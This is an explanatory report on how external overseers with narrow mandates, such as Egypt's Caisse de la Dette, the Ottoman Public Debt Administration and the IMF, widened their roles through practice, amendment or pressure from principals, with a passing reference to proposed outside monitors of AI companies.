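# Scope creep of external monitors and overseers with narrow mandates

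## What counts as an overseer widening its role?

An external overseer is an outsider whom an authority appoints to watch, hold or manage something that belongs to a state or an organisation. Examples include the foreign officials who collected Ottoman taxes for European bondholders, the inspectors who count a country's nuclear material, the monitor whom a court places inside a company after a fraud, and the United States as holder of Venezuela's oil revenue in 2026. Such overseers usually start with one limited job. Scope creep is the widening of that job beyond its first terms, whether through daily practice or a series of amendments. Anyone deciding whether to admit an overseer will want to know how often scope creep happens and under what conditions. Proposals to place outside monitors over the chips, accounts and safety practices of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have raised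 the question again.

In this report, the principal is the government, creditor group, court or treaty body that appoints the overseer and that the overseer answers to. The host is the state or organisation being overseen. The mandate is the written statement of what the overseer may do, what it may oversee, for whom and for how long. It may be a treaty, a court order or a clause in a loan contract.

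Two kinds of arrangement concern money. In a receivership, an outsider collects a debtor's revenue and pays creditors from it before passing on the rest. This is normally pledged revenue, a tax or other income that the debtor promised its creditors as security for a loan. In a custody account, one party holds money that belongs to another and releases it under set conditions. A receiver has to collect the money, often with its own staff in the customs house, while a custodian can receive it in an office abroad.

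### Why governments let outsiders collect their taxes

Queralt (2020), in *State Building in the Era of International Finance*, lists thirteen countries where creditors or their governments set up receiverships between 1870 and 1913. This was a large concession, because the state handed a tax to foreigners. Creditors could rarely sue a foreign state, because sovereign immunity shielded it from their courts, but they could refuse to lend it more money. From the 1820s the London Stock Exchange also would not list new bonds from a government that had defaulted and not settled. A settlement reopened the market and reduced the debt. Between 1870 and 1925 creditors wrote off an average of 23 per cent of the outstanding debt, often as part of a package that included foreign financial control. Their home governments added diplomatic pressure, which grew from the 1870s as the great powers competed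 for influence. In many cases the debtor had also pledged a particular tax years before, hoping for a lower interest rate, so both sides already knew what the creditors would ask for. The local government still had to agree, and usually did so reluctantly, though Queralt notes that the authorities in Honduras welcomed the idea.

It is less clear whether borrowers got their cheaper loans. Queralt coded the prospectuses of sovereign loans floated in London between 1858 and 1914 and compared loans with and without a specific pledge. Before investors founded the Corporation of Foreign Bondholders in 1868 to negotiate on their behalf, loans with a pledge carried roughly three quarters of a percentage point more interest. Afterwards the difference almost disappeared, but the comparison doesn't clearly show that pledged loans became cheaper than the others. Queralt argues that only shaky borrowers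 offered pledges at first, and that investors later believed they could seize what a borrower had promised.

*Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment* (Mitchener and Weidenmier, 2005) reports a much larger effect after default. Where creditor powers applied military pressure or political control, the extra interest that investors demanded fell by about eight percentage points, and defaulters that gave up control of their finances for a long period could borrow large sums again. Because the paper groups military force with foreign control of tax collection, the figure doesn't isolate the effect of receiverships, but it suggests why a finance minister might have agreed to one.

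### Five ways a role can widen

An invented case helps distinguish the ways an overseer's role can grow. Suppose a copper-mining country owes money to foreign bondholders. It agrees with them that mining companies will pay the state's royalties into an account at a foreign bank. Each month the bank sends a fixed sum to the bondholders and passes the rest to the country's treasury. The account closes after five years. The bank is the overseer, the bondholders are its principal, the country is the host, and a two-page contract is the mandate.

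| What widens | Under the first contract | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The bank receives royalties and pays bondholders | Its staff also weigh the ore at the port |
| Assets or people covered | Copper royalties | Timber royalties and customs duties as well |
| Powers | The bank sees what enters and leaves the account | It advises on the budget, later blocks payments it dislikes, and in the end pays the ministries' bills itself |
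| Length of life | Five years | Ten years, then until the country repays the last bond |
| Purposes or masters | Repaying the bondholders | A foreign government gains the right to instruct the bank, and holds money back until the country changes its foreign policy |

These changes can happen separately. The bank could hold copper money for fifty years without ever gaining a say over the budget, or it could get a veto in its second year and still leave on time in its fifth. An overseer can also gain in one respect while losing in another, so saying only that it "grew" is not very informative.

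The powers row deserves the closest attention because it shows who makes the decisions. If the bank can only observe, the treasury still makes its own choices. The same is true if the bank can only advise, although a treasury that ignores the advice may pay more for its next loan. Once the bank can veto a payment, the treasury can no longer act alone, and once the bank runs the payments, the treasury no longer makes the decision at all. The formal rank of a power is only a rough guide to how much it matters, since a veto over one budget line may matter less than advice that no minister dares to refuse.

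An overseer widens its role when it goes beyond its first mandate, which includes any powers held in reserve. If the copper price doubles, twice as much money passes through the account and the bank may hire more clerks, but its role stays the same. Using a reserve power does not widen the role either. Queralt describes a Bulgarian loan of 1892, secured on state railways and harbour revenues, under which bondholders could take over the railways six months after a default and sell them after two years. If they had done so, they would have been acting under the original bargain.

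### Practice, amendment and replacement

It also matters who made the change. In growth by practice, the overseer does more while the text of its mandate stays the same. Our bank sends inspectors to the port because it suspects that the mining companies understate their tonnage. Nobody signs anything, and the treasury learns of it when the inspectors arrive. *Mission Creep* (2025), an article on American military deployments, describes how an operation can expand in the same way without a new vote in Congress, because each step may be lawful under an existing authorisation.

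Growth by amendment happens when those who appointed the overseer change its mandate, with or without the host's free agreement, as when the bondholders and the country sign a second contract that adds timber royalties. The change is recorded in a dated, signed document, and somebody had the chance to refuse it. But an amendment may come long after the change it records. *Mission Creep, Mission Push and Discretion in Sociological Perspective* (Babb and Buira, 2004) gives an example from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty. The Fund's founding articles of 1944 did not provide for policy conditions on loans. It began to attach them in the 1950s, but an amendment legally authorized the practice only in 1969. Someone who read only the articles would date the change more than a decade too late.

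Whether an overseer's role grew through practice or by amendment does not show who wanted it to grow. Babb and Buira use "mission push" for expansion driven by the demands of powerful principals rather than by the overseer's own wish to grow. Principals can bring about such expansion with a new contract, or with a telephone call that leaves the existing one unchanged.

Replacing an overseer is different from widening its role. Suppose the bondholders' home government loses patience, lands troops, puts its own officials in the treasury and closes the account. Foreign control over the country has grown enormously, but the bank has lost its job. Calling this the last stage of the bank's scope creep would blame a limited overseer for a government's decision. The bank may have contributed, for instance by supplying the reports that the government used as its reason, but that causal claim needs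 its own evidence. Real cases can be harder to classify, since the same clerks may stay at the same desks under the new rulers. The useful test is whether the old mandate still limits what they may do.

Widening and replacement are only two of the possible outcomes. The bank's role may stay stable, with the bank making sixty monthly payments and then closing the account. It may lose powers, as when a later contract takes its inspectors off the dock. The host may capture it, as when the local manager comes to depend on the finance minister for other business and approves whatever the ministry sends. A new government may expel it by ordering the mining companies to pay the treasury directly. Capture is the hardest of these to spot from documents, because a captured overseer can hold wide powers on paper and use none of them. An overseer can also widen its role for ten years and then be removed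 within a week, so the result depends partly on when the observer stops looking.

### Mission creep and function creep

Two older expressions have much the same meaning. "Mission creep" comes from the American military. Word Spy traces it to a 1993 report on Somalia, where a force sent to stop clan warfare and deliver aid had "unofficially widened its role" to rebuilding houses, digging wells and creating police forces. In September 1993 General Joseph Hoar, who headed the American command for the region, warned of "additional mission creep" if American troops had to stay indefinitely, according to a Joint Chiefs of Staff history of the operation. The term later spread to civilian bodies, and Babb and Buira define it as the systematic shifting of an organisation's activities away from its original mandate.

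"Function creep" refers to people putting data or tools to new uses. Clarke (1991), in *The Tax File Number Scheme*, already treated it as a popular expression. Clarke was writing about an Australian identification number that the government promised in May 1988 to use only for tax administration. Official guidelines confined its use to "taxation law", but a 1984 definition of that term covered any Act that the Commissioner of Taxation administered. The government could therefore extend the number to a new field by giving the Commissioner another Act to administer, as it did with the collection of child maintenance. Further announcements in 1990 extended the number to pensions, student assistance and the matching of records between agencies.

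Clarke, a critic of the scheme, concluded that the government's assurances had been worthless. Even if that judgment is too harsh, his account shows that officials can stretch a mandate that looks narrow, without amending it, if one of its definitions allows it.

The expression has since become common in writing about technology. An essay from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, gives the example of an employer that starts using its workplace entry system to track attendance. Lageson (2026), in *Criminal Data Function Creep*, applies the term to criminal records in automated background checks.

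An overseer can be subject to both mission creep and function creep. If our bank starts to vet the national budget, that is mission creep. Function creep occurs if a foreign tax office obtains the bank's payment records and uses them to pursue the mining companies, while the bank still does exactly what the contract requires. Function creep is easy to miss in a study of mandates because the overseer has done nothing new.

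### Why a wider role may be justified

"Mission creep" and "function creep" both imply an accusation. NATO's commanders in Bosnia in 1996 cited mission creep, without ever defining it, as a reason to turn down tasks, including some that may well have belonged to their mission. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that hundreds of publications a year used the term as a criticism but none had analysed it. He defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. On that definition, the complaint is that a change of kind looks like a change of degree and so escapes the debate it needed. The definition does not settle what the outcome of that debate should be.

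An overseer's first mandate is a guess about what the job will require, and it may be wrong. The bank cannot tell whether it has received the right royalties unless somebody checks the weight of the ore, so inspectors who do this still serve the purpose both sides agreed to. A similar argument arose over Haiti, where the US government had said its troops would leave everyday policing to the Haitians. When the troops' role grew, *Haiti Clashes Raise 'Mission Creep' Fear* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reported that critics thought it had exceeded the operation's original scope, while the Pentagon held that the operation could not succeed without the larger role. Both claims can be true. A host may even ask for more oversight, as a country might add timber royalties to the account in return for a cheaper loan.

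An overseer that wants more power would also claim necessity, so the claim cannot settle the matter. Much depends on whether the wider role still serves the original purpose, whether the host could have refused it without serious harm, and whether anyone can take the new power back. The ore inspectors' wider role serves the original purpose, but nobody asked the treasury, so it had no chance to refuse. A short amendment could fix that. The foreign government that withholds copper money to change the country's foreign policy is not serving the original purpose, even with a signed amendment.

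## Why would an overseer with a narrow mandate grow?

An overseer that claims to need a wider role may be right, and simple arithmetic can show why. Take a foreign receiver whose only job is to collect a country's customs duties and pay its bondholders 1.5 million a year from them. The money available is

revenue = trade × tariff × (1 − share smuggled)

Suppose goods worth 10 million enter the country each year, the tariff is 20 per cent, and smugglers bring in 30 per cent of the goods without paying it. The receiver collects 1.4 million and cannot pay the bondholders in full, however careful its clerks are.

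| Situation | Trade | Share smuggled | Revenue | Against debt service of 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 million | 30% | 1.4 million | 0.1 million short |
| With a border guard | 10 million | 20% | 1.6 million | 0.1 million over |
| Civil war, with the guard | 7 million | 20% | 1.12 million | 0.38 million short |
| Civil war, perfect collection | 7 million | 0% | 1.4 million | 0.1 million short |

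A border guard that cut smuggling to 20 per cent would bring in another 200,000. The receiver could then pay the bondholders if the guard cost no more than 100,000 a year. Civil war is a harder problem, because even perfect collection would leave the receiver short. The receiver therefore has a stake in public order, although its contract mentions only customs duties. It also has a stake in tariff law. At the original levels of trade and smuggling, a tariff of about 21.5 per cent would have covered the debt, but a higher tariff also makes smuggling more profitable.

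The shortfall might lead a receiver to want a guard of its own, such as the one the American receivership in the Dominican Republic set up, but it doesn't give the receiver a right to act. The receiver could instead report the shortfall and leave the host to police the frontier, or the bondholders could accept less in a bad year.

The political scientist Ernst Haas used the word "spillover" for a similar process in the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries jointly managed two industries from the 1950s. A common market in coal works badly if each country's railways favour its own mines, so people who gained from the market had a reason to ask for common decisions on transport too. Barnett and Finnemore describe a later example in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, which began when the United Nations and the European Union started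 training police in non-Western countries. Professional police need courts and prisons, courts need lawyers, and lawyers need a code of law, so the police training grew into a package of legal reforms.

Almost every public task depends on some other task, so this reasoning can explain any expansion after the fact but is much less useful for predicting where an overseer will stop.

### Evasion and enforcement

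Smugglers would also respond to the guard. If it patrols the roads, they can land goods on an empty beach, bribe a customs clerk or declare silk as cotton. To stop them, the receiver would want boats, the power to dismiss its clerks, access to importers' books and courts that will convict smugglers. Most of these are powers over people who never signed the loan contract. Because each new power gives smugglers a reason to find another way around it, enforcement can keep growing even if trade and the tariff stay the same.

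A lender has a comparable problem, because a government can break its promises once it has the loan. To avoid this, the IMF can require the government to pass a law or devalue its currency before it receives any money. The Fund calls this a prior action. Babb and Buira count 45 prior actions in the Fund's 1997 loan to Ukraine.

However, a government can miss a target in good faith. The IMF economists Mussa and Savastano, whom Babb and Buira cite, found that borrowing governments failed to meet the formal conditions in most programmes between 1973 and 1997. A failed harvest or a lost vote in parliament can cause such failures as easily as bad faith can. An overseer that treats every missed target as evasion will ask for more power than it needs.

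### Requests from principals and hosts

Sometimes an overseer grows because its principals ask it to, which is known as mission push. This appeals to principals because it is usually cheaper to give another task to an overseer already in the country than to send a new one. In the early 2000s the IMF began to include measures against money laundering and terrorist financing in its loan programmes. Babb and Buira saw little reason to think that its staff had expertise in either, but the measures fitted American foreign policy after September 2001. The Fund's director of external relations answered complaints about creeping conditions by saying that "we as an institution are being asked to do much, much more".

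Hosts also ask overseers to take on more work, often because the overseer is good at its job, as when the foreign-run Chinese customs service took on lighthouses and the post. Barnett and Finnemore explain the appeal of such overseers with an argument from the sociologist Max Weber. People are more willing to accept the authority of officials who apply general rules and have specialised knowledge, because these officials seem to be serving others rather than exercising power over them. Barnett and Finnemore say the World Bank's experts and reputation for neutrality gave it far more influence over development policy than its share of aid money would suggest.

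Governments also turn to overseers for reasons other than competence. *The Political Economy of International Organizations* (Dreher and Lang, 2016) reviews the argument that governments invite the IMF in so that they can blame it for unpopular policies. The evidence from elections is mixed. Some studies find more IMF lending after elections, as expected if governments put off bad news, but lending has also been found to rise before elections, when governments want money to spend.

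A government may also want an outsider's help against opponents at home. Güven (2018), in *Whither the Post-Washington Consensus?*, reports that Ukrainian officials themselves asked for the anti-corruption conditions in their country's IMF loans of 2014 and 2015. In Brazil the federal government used World Bank loans to impose fiscal discipline on the states. So one part of a host may agree to more oversight that another part has to live with.

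### Loose wording and distant principals

An overseer with a vague mandate can take on more without asking anyone. The IMF's founding articles list "high levels of employment and real income" among the aims it should help achieve. In the 1980s the Fund began to require privatisation and freer trade, arguing that it had a duty to promote growth. Joseph Gold, who had long headed its legal department, objected that neither logic nor law allowed the Fund to turn a purpose into jurisdiction over economic growth. His distinction applies to any mandate, because a purpose describes what the founders hoped for and does not necessarily authorize the overseer to do whatever would achieve it.

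An overseer's role can also grow when people broaden what a word covers. Barnett and Finnemore use "security" as an example. When the word meant safety from foreign armies, the United Nations had little reason to look inside a country. During the struggle against apartheid, the Security Council classed human rights abuses in South Africa as threats to security, which gave the UN grounds to get involved there. The Council consists of governments, so officials did not make that change alone, but Barnett and Finnemore describe officials of several international bodies as leading advocates of the wider meaning.

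Principal-agent theory offers one explanation of why an overseer's principals, the parties it acts for, let it stretch its mandate. The overseer is their agent. An agent usually knows more about the work than its principals, may want different things, and takes resources to monitor. When many principals share an agent, each does all the work of its own checking but shares the benefit with the others, so they all check too little. Dreher and Lang describe how staff can then reinterpret their rules in small steps, each too small to be worth contesting, that add up to a large change.

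In line with this account, Vaubel and colleagues (reviewed by Dreher and Lang) found that international organisations have fewer staff when the largest contributor pays a bigger share of the budget. A contributor that pays a bigger share has more reason to check how the organisation spends the money. By the same reasoning, an overseer with one attentive principal should stay closer to its mandate than an overseer with forty.

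Barnett and Finnemore object that the theory has to assume what the agent wants. A lawyer has her own interests before she takes on a client, but an international organisation starts with a mission that its principals wrote, so its separate interests are harder to identify. Many officials of NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed the expansion of their own organisations in the 1990s, even though researchers often assume that officials want bigger budgets and more territory.

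### The wish to survive

The assumption of self-interest is more convincing when an organisation is short of work, as the IMF has been more than once. In its first years, the United States barred it from lending to countries that received Marshall Plan aid, and blocked other loans until it adopted strict conditions. Borrowing fell to zero in 1950. According to Babb and Buira, the Fund then found a niche in lending to developing countries, especially in Latin America. Limits on budget deficits and credit were easy to measure, and they gave the Fund a role that its most powerful member supported.

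In the early 1970s the system of fixed exchange rates collapsed, and the International Monetary Fund lost the job of overseeing it. Dreher and Lang credit the Fund's staff with finding new work in longer loans to poorer countries. But private banks were lending to many of the same countries without conditions, and Babb and Buira note that the Fund, short of borrowers, had to soften some of its own conditions. An overseer that wants to survive can therefore take on new tasks while giving up power over the hosts whose business it needs.

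### How the IMF's loan conditions grew

All these pressures have acted on the IMF, so its history is a useful test. The test is imperfect because the IMF also lends money, and a government that needs a loan will concede more to a lender than to an inspector.

Bradlow and Grossman, in *Limited Mandates and Intertwined Problems*, describe a post-war order in which international organisations had only a limited ability to interfere in their members' internal affairs. The International Monetary Fund's original mandate was narrow. It was to oversee exchange rates and lend to members that ran short of foreign currency, so that they would not have to shrink their economies. Its articles did not include loan conditions, and they allowed governments to restrict the movement of capital across their borders.

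Babb and Buira trace three layers of conditions. In the 1950s the Fund began to limit budget deficits and credit growth. In the 1970s it added conditions about repaying private creditors. Babb and Buira examined letters of intent, in which borrowers set out their promises, from six Latin American and Caribbean countries. Less than 20 per cent of the letters from 1972 to 1981 included a formal condition that the government not fall behind on foreign payments, compared with nearly 80 per cent from 1982 to 1996.

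The third layer, from the 1980s, was "structural" conditions such as privatisation and freer trade, and later new bankruptcy laws and bank supervision. These are harder to reverse than a deficit target. A government can in theory return to its old budget policy once the loan ends, but it cannot easily take back a company it has sold. Conditions accumulated in Peru's agreements, for example. The 1954 agreement was two pages long and contained no explicit conditions of this kind. The 1963 agreement had six pages and included fiscal and monetary targets. By 1993 the agreement had thirteen pages and covered privatisation and labour law.

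A structural performance criterion is a reform that a borrower must complete or risk losing the next payment. The average programme had 2 of them in 1987, 6 in 1990, 12 in 1995 and 16 in 1997, then 12 in 1999. Prior actions rose from fewer than one for every two loans in 1987–90 to more than five per loan in 1997–2000. During the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, structural commitments of all kinds reached 73 for Thailand, 94 for South Korea and 140 for Indonesia. These counts are crude, since a demand to sell the state telephone company matters more than several demands to publish statistics.

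Staff also gained more say over what happened when a government missed a condition. They could recommend a waiver, which let payments continue, and the Fund's board usually agreed. They also set structural benchmarks, intermediate steps such as sending a bill to parliament. Missing one would rarely stop a loan, but missing many could, and the IMF acknowledged in a 2001 report that it was unclear how staff would decide how many was too many. Borrowers thus faced more conditions and were less sure which ones mattered.

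The Fund tried to limit its own conditions. Its 1979 guidelines recommended keeping them to a minimum, but the great expansion followed anyway. New guidelines in 2002 again called for fewer conditions. Babb and Buira expected the new guidelines to fail too, and cited Turkey's 2003 loan, which had 38 prior actions and 42 structural benchmarks.

That forecast was too pessimistic, at least for some subjects. Güven compared 100 large IMF loans to countries outside Europe, half from the financial years 2002 to 2008 and half from 2009 to 2016. Conditions on public and corporate governance had once been nearly as common as those on banking and finance, but their number fell sharply. Anti-corruption conditions became very rare, with Ukraine the only major exception. Conditions on budgets, central banks and financial regulation remained common. The Fund had moved back towards the subjects it knew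 best. In 2009 it also abolished structural performance criteria, but the next payment still depends on periodic programme reviews, which leave room for discretion.

Dreher and Lang, writing two years before Güven, concluded that the widening of conditions had not reversed. The disagreement may come from what each counted. Güven looked only at conditions in place when the Fund approved a loan, and left out the large European programmes. Dreher and Lang use one of these, the Greek programme, as their example of conditions that can touch virtually every area of economic policy.

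Climate change and gender inequality are more recent additions to the IMF's research. *Global Governance Unbound?* (2024), a draft paper, used software to sort 3,571 IMF research papers from 2004 to 2018 by topic. It found that both subjects were rare before 2015 and rose sharply around 2016, although each climate topic still made up less than 1 per cent of the material. The volume of research stayed roughly constant, so the new subjects probably displaced some work on older ones.

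Publishing research gives the Fund no power over borrowers, so the draft also examined the Fund's lending to 106 countries between 2000 and 2019. In the later years, countries with rising damage from climate disasters, or with improving gender equality, received larger and more frequent loans. The climate result is weak evidence that the Fund's role has widened, because a hurricane that destroys a country's exports creates the kind of foreign currency shortage that the Fund was founded to relieve. The gender strategy that the Fund adopted in 2022 and a new trust that was providing climate finance by 2023 are clearer signs of a wider role.

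### Staff or the US Treasury?

Babb and Buira hold the US Treasury mainly responsible for the IMF's expansion since the 1980s. In 1985 Treasury Secretary Baker called on the IMF and the World Bank to help liberalise markets and strengthen the private sector. In the 1990s the Treasury under Robert Rubin pressed for an amendment that would have let the IMF require borrowers to remove capital controls. The IMF continued to promote free capital movement even as the head of its research department conceded that such movement did not contribute to higher economic growth. Babb and Buira take the IMF's persistence as a sign of outside pressure rather than conviction.

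Their case is circumstantial, as they acknowledge, because outsiders could not see the staff's internal discussions. Buira also worked for the secretariat of the G24, a group of developing countries with an interest in the answer. One detail in their paper counts against their case. During the 1980s the staff proposed many structural conditions to the Fund's Executive Board, where representatives of developing countries at first resisted them fiercely.

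Two statistical studies that Dreher and Lang review, by Stone and by Copelovitch, found that IMF loans carried more conditions when the staff had more control over their design. Powerful members could still take control when they had strong interests at stake and agreed with one another. Their intervention did not always add conditions, since temporary members of the UN Security Council, whose votes the great powers want, received loans with fewer.

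Both explanations probably hold, for different parts of the growth. The United States insisted in the 1950s that loans carry conditions and backed the turn to market reform in the 1980s, while staff with room to design individual loans added more conditions. Pressure from members best explains the Fund's work on subjects far from its staff's training, such as terrorist financing. Staff and management seem to have had more influence than members on the expansion into climate and gender. *Global Governance Unbound?* stresses the incentives of staff and of managing directors who want to make a mark, and cites research finding that staff raised the profile of climate change while largely avoiding scrutiny by member governments.

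### What holds an overseer back

Neither explanation accounts for the collapse of the governance conditions. Güven found no clear link to the wishes of powerful members, and IMF staff still believed that good governance mattered. He attributes the retreat to practical limits, above all resistance from borrowers. In the boom years before 2008, many borrowers could raise money elsewhere and had little interest in intrusive programmes. The Fund made new commitments of less than 2 billion SDR (its unit of account, then worth roughly $1.50) in its 2007 and 2008 financial years, and it laid off staff. Its lending recovered after the crisis, but new lenders, including some led by China, gave borrowers more choice. Countries without such alternatives were less able to resist. A World Bank specialist told Güven that the Bank could push governance reform more freely with its smaller clients.

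Rivalry among principals limits growth less reliably. If two creditor governments distrust each other, neither will readily sign an amendment that might give the other more influence through the receiver. But Copelovitch finds that members control the staff best when their interests align, which implies that quarrelling principals also monitor the overseer less effectively. Rivalry may therefore stop an overseer from growing by amendment but not through practice.

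Money and expertise also limit how far an overseer expands. The border guard is worth having only if it brings in more than it costs, and IMF economists who study gender budgeting have less time to study exchange rates. A 2008 internal report on the Fund's work in Kenya complained that governance concerns had dominated its strategy and that the work had become "bogged down". A former regional deputy director told Güven that when the Fund tried to deal with the deep causes of a country's problems, "the list grows and grows". But expense restrains an overseer only if the overseer pays it, and a receiver that deducts the guard's wages from customs revenue before passing on the rest is making the host pay.

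Capture can weaken an overseer without changing its mandate. From 2012 the World Bank required an analysis of governance and corruption for every project. A specialist in a large country office told Güven that staff sometimes diluted the analysis to "a tick-box exercise", depending on their understanding with the client government. The Bank's formal oversight had widened, but it amounted to very little in those projects. Capture by someone other than the host can have the opposite effect. Dreher and Lang note that interest groups often find it easier to win favours from international bodies than from national agencies, because voters know less about what international bodies do. If bondholders captured our customs receiver, they would probably want it to have more power over the treasury.

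## How did foreign debt and customs administrations change in Egypt, the Ottoman Empire and China?

Foreigners ran a customs service in China from 1854, a debt office in Egypt from 1876 and another in the Ottoman Empire from 1881. At first, the customs service only worked out what importers owed, and the debt offices only passed pledged taxes to bondholders. All three later did much more. Who wanted the extra work done differed by country, and this affected how easily anyone could take the new powers back.

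### Egypt's debt office and the Dual Control

By 1876 the Khedive Ismail, who ruled Egypt formally as a vassal of the Ottoman sultan, had borrowed heavily in Europe. The US Library of Congress's Country Studies says that Stephen Cave, a British member of parliament sent to examine the accounts, thought Egypt could pay its debts if creditors gave it time. The creditors would not wait, and in May 1876, after suspending payment on his treasury bills, Ismail created the Caisse de la Dette Publique, or public debt office. Revenue from the most productive provinces went straight to the Caisse, whose commissioners paid the bondholders. The first three commissioners represented Austria-Hungary, France and Italy, according to Wikipedia's *Caisse de la Dette*, and a British commissioner joined them in 1877. The commissioners could sue the Egyptian government to enforce the arrangement.

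In November 1876 Ismail also accepted two controllers, one British and one French, to supervise his government's finances, an arrangement that became known as the Dual Control. The controllers were separate from the Caisse, although the same European governments backed both.

By 1877 debt payments were taking more than 60 per cent of Egypt's revenue. The next year, at French insistence, the creditor governments called for an inquiry. Ismail offered a partial one. Cromer, who was then the British debt commissioner Evelyn Baring, records in *Modern Egypt* (1908) that the commissioners refused to take part and that Ismail then agreed to a full inquiry. The investigators could question any official and demand any record. They blamed Ismail's government for the crisis and proposed limits on his power. He accepted a cabinet with two European ministers and handed it the administration of the country.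 Other Europeans took well-paid posts below them, including thirty British officers in the land survey.

The commissioners had a practical reason to refuse the smaller inquiry, since they could not judge whether the pledged taxes would last without knowing what else the government owed and spent. Their refusal helped open the whole government to foreign inspection. But the new ministers did not work for the Caisse, and they depended on the British and French governments for support.

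Opposition grew quickly. The new cabinet put 2,500 army officers on half pay, and a group of officers occupied the finance ministry. An assembly of Egyptian notables demanded that the European ministers answer to it. In April 1879 Ismail sided with the assembly and appointed an Egyptian cabinet, which dismissed the Europeans. The debt commissioners used their existing powers and sued. Britain and France went further and pressed the sultan to remove Ismail. The sultan deposed him on 26 June in a telegram addressed to "the ex-khedive Ismail".

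Ismail's son Tawfiq was more compliant. The Dual Control returned, and an international commission drew up the Law of Liquidation of July 1880, which limited the government to half of Egypt's revenue and sent the rest to the Caisse. Debt had taken a larger share in 1877, but Egypt could not change the new limit alone. Foreign control had grown by amendment, which Tawfiq was in no position to refuse after Ismail's removal.

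In 1881 and 1882 army officers led by Colonel Ahmad Urabi forced their way into the government to end European influence. Britain bombarded Alexandria in July 1882, defeated Urabi's army in September and stayed. The Dual Control ended soon afterwards, but the Caisse survived.

Stolz (2021), in *'Impossible to provide an accurate estimate'*, describes an influential older view that the Caisse's agents helped to bring about the occupation. This view has some merit, because the inquiry led to the European cabinet, which provoked the officers and the assembly. The Caisse's work gave both Britain and France a reason to interfere in Egypt, but Britain also feared for the Suez Canal, its route to India. France had commissioners in the same office and bondholders with the same complaints, yet it withdrew its ships before the bombardment, and Britain invaded alone.

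Cromer returned to Egypt in 1883 as Britain's representative and became the most powerful man in the country. His power in this second post came from the British garrison, and the Caisse often obstructed him, so his rise was not simply an expansion of the debt office.

### Paying for a war from the reserve fund

Britain now occupied Egypt, but other powers still had commissioners at the Caisse, and international agreements still governed the budget. The London Convention of 1885 set a ceiling on administrative spending. Britain's foreign secretary, Lansdowne, complained in *Despatch to His Majesty's Ambassador at Paris Forwarding Agreements* (1904) that the Caisse had begun by receiving certain revenues for bondholders and that its functions had "in practice become much more extensive". Egypt needed the commissioners' consent to issue a new loan or draw on its general reserve. The commissioners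 received the pledged taxes directly from the collecting departments, along with the net income of the railways, the telegraphs and the port of Alexandria. They also claimed the right to ensure that Egypt carried out all its international financial agreements.

Lansdowne wanted these powers abolished, so his account calls for caution. His phrase "in practice" suggests that the commissioners had taken powers they were not given, but he also traced the system to the law of 1880 and the convention of 1885, which governments had negotiated. He did not distinguish the powers granted by those texts from any that the commissioners had acquired by habit. Their claim to police every agreement looks most like a power acquired through practice.

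A dispute in 1896 tested the limits of the commissioners' powers. An Egyptian army under British command was advancing up the Nile to retake Dongola, a province of the Sudan that Egypt had given up in the 1880s. The Caisse held a reserve of about £2.75 million, and its commissioners could release part of it for extraordinary expenditure if the Egyptian government asked. On 26 March they voted four to two to advance £500,000 for the campaign, according to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates. The French and Russian commissioners protested, the French government held that a majority was not enough, and French bondholders sued.

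On 8 June the Mixed Tribunal, one of the international courts in Egypt, ruled against the majority. The Spectator, a British magazine hostile to the ruling, reported that the judges had found the British, German, Austro-Hungarian and Italian commissioners guilty of abusing their trust. An appeal failed, and the Egyptian government had to repay about £528,000 with interest. The Spectator took the appeal judgment to mean that any of the six commissioners could veto a withdrawal. Britain's Chancellor of the Exchequer, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, however, described it in Hansard as a right for one commissioner to appeal to the court against all the others.

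The court thus held the commissioners to a stricter reading of their mandate, at the request of the bondholders whom the Caisse existed to serve. The war continued. Britain lent Egypt the money for the repayment and another £270,000 for railway materials, at 2.75 per cent interest. The legal limit on the debt office had worked as intended, but one result was that Egypt owed more to Britain, whose troops occupied the country. Hicks Beach told the Commons that the loan was "rather likely to prolong that occupation".

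The Caisse lost most of its extra powers through a diplomatic exchange between Britain and France in April 1904. Britain accepted France's leading role in Morocco. In return, under the UK Government's *Declaration between the United Kingdom and France respecting Egypt and Morocco* (1905), France agreed not to ask for an end date to the British occupation and consented to a new Egyptian financial decree. According to Lansdowne's despatch, the decree limited the Caisse to receiving certain taxes and paying interest, with no say over general administration. It let Egypt borrow without the Caisse's consent, removed the ceiling on spending, and made the land tax the pledged revenue in place of customs and railway receipts. It also required the commissioners to hand over £5.5 million in savings that had accumulated in their accounts from a debt conversion of 1890. As a concession to bondholders,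 Egypt postponed its right to convert the main debts until 1910 and 1912.

Austria, Germany, Italy and Russia still had to agree, but their citizens held little of the debt. The overseer had several governments behind it, yet it lost power once the two most important ones settled an unrelated dispute. Egyptians and the British officials who supervised their budget both gained more freedom in how to use it.

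The Caisse itself was harder to remove. Hansard (1904) records a minister telling the Commons in August that it would last until Egypt had paid off three classes of debt, which could not happen before July 1912. India Office Records' *Report of the Special Mission to Egypt under Lord Milner* (1921) includes a British official's proposal to replace the Caisse with a financial commissioner who would also audit the government and help to prepare its budget. That would have restored much of what the 1904 decree took away. India Office Records' *Internal Affairs* describes a later decision to negotiate the Caisse's abolition, because foreign control of this kind did not fit Egypt's position as an independent state.

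### The Ottoman debt administration

The Ottoman government took its first foreign loan in 1854, during the Crimean War. Britain and France guaranteed the interest on further borrowing in 1855 and insisted on two commissioners to check that the money was spent on the war. About a dozen more loans followed before the government began to default in October 1875. The Globalist's *Turkey's Financial Crisis* (2002) says that delegates to the Congress of Berlin in 1878 considered putting Ottoman finances under officials of the European powers. The sultan avoided this by reaching an agreement with the bondholders. His Decree of Muharrem created the Ottoman Public Debt Administration (OPDA) in December 1881.

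The decree cut the nominal debt by almost half. In exchange the government gave up the salt and tobacco monopolies, the stamp and spirits duties, the fish tax and, in some districts, a tax on silk, along with payments due from Bulgaria, Cyprus and Eastern Rumelia. It could not take these revenues back until it paid off the debt. A council of seven, most of whom represented foreign bondholders and banks, ran the OPDA. The government could send a commissioner to its meetings and examine its books, but could not interfere. Arbitrators, half of them chosen by each side, would settle disputes.

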